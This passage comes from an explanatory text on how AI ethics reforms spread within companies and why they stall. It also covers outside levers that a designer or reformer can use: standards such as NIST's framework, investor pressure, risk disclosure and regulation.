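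Companies usually moved from common to emerging practices through individual effort. Volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch, and in several cases the company created a full-time team because of their results. One participant circulated screenshots of bad results to build support. The next step was to make the work part of people's jobs, with a way to escalate problems and hold teams to their promises. Practitioners hoped that companies would eventually assign full-time staff to change the organisation, so that everyone else could do the ethics work.

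The emerging practice in the last row of the table isn't an improvement. A company can create new measures and share out responsibility while still promoting people for launching on time. The later review by Deng and colleagues found much more formal ethics work but the same complaint that it gets low priority, which suggests that many companies stopped at this point.

The study took its early findings to a conference workshop, where 13 groups discussed what might help. Several wanted an absolute veto over AI systems for people ranging from individual employees to board members. The groups also noticed that reforms depend on each other. For example, a meeting where staff can question executives won't achieve much if staff are afraid to speak. These are informed hopes rather than evidence, but they suggest that the designer should ask for a budget for testers and a named person to run the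 tests along with the rule. Otherwise the rule may remain after the designer leaves, with nobody to carry it out.

### Changing the rules outside the company

If a company can undo any reform it makes, a Reformer may do better to change what the company is held accountable for. Wong argued in 2025 that researchers put too much effort into tools for individual workers, who, like Francine, often can't change anything by speaking up. Wong wants more effort to go into standards, laws, investment and disclosure, which affect many companies at once.

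A standard can give someone a reason to be included in decisions. NIST's AI risk framework lists UX experts among the people to involve when designing and deploying AI, so a designer at a company that follows the framework can cite it when asking to join a review. Wong suggests deliberately writing such "handholds" into standards and laws. Privacy law accidentally provided one through privacy assessments.

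Investors could also press for change, and an executive who ignores a designer's question may pay attention if a large shareholder asks it. Some funds already consider companies' environmental and social records, and Wong proposes that they also consider the privacy and AI risks of companies' software. Regulators could require listed companies to disclose those risks.

Wong offers an argument and examples but does not test whether these changes work. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it. Disclosure can produce vague warnings that lawyers copy each year. Investors mostly want a return, so their pressure may have the same weakness as the business case. Wong also cautions that drawing attention to staff who do this work can expose them to surveillance or retaliation.

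Governments can repeal outside rules too, as the US hiring guidelines show. But changing a regulation usually takes a public procedure in which opponents can object, whereas Google could revise its principles with a blog post. *Minimum Viable Ethics* credits ethics staff with real changes inside companies but warns against relying on them without strong regulation. The designer's rule would be safer if a law required the screen-reader test, although a law covering every company would probably be less specific than the rule the designer wanted.
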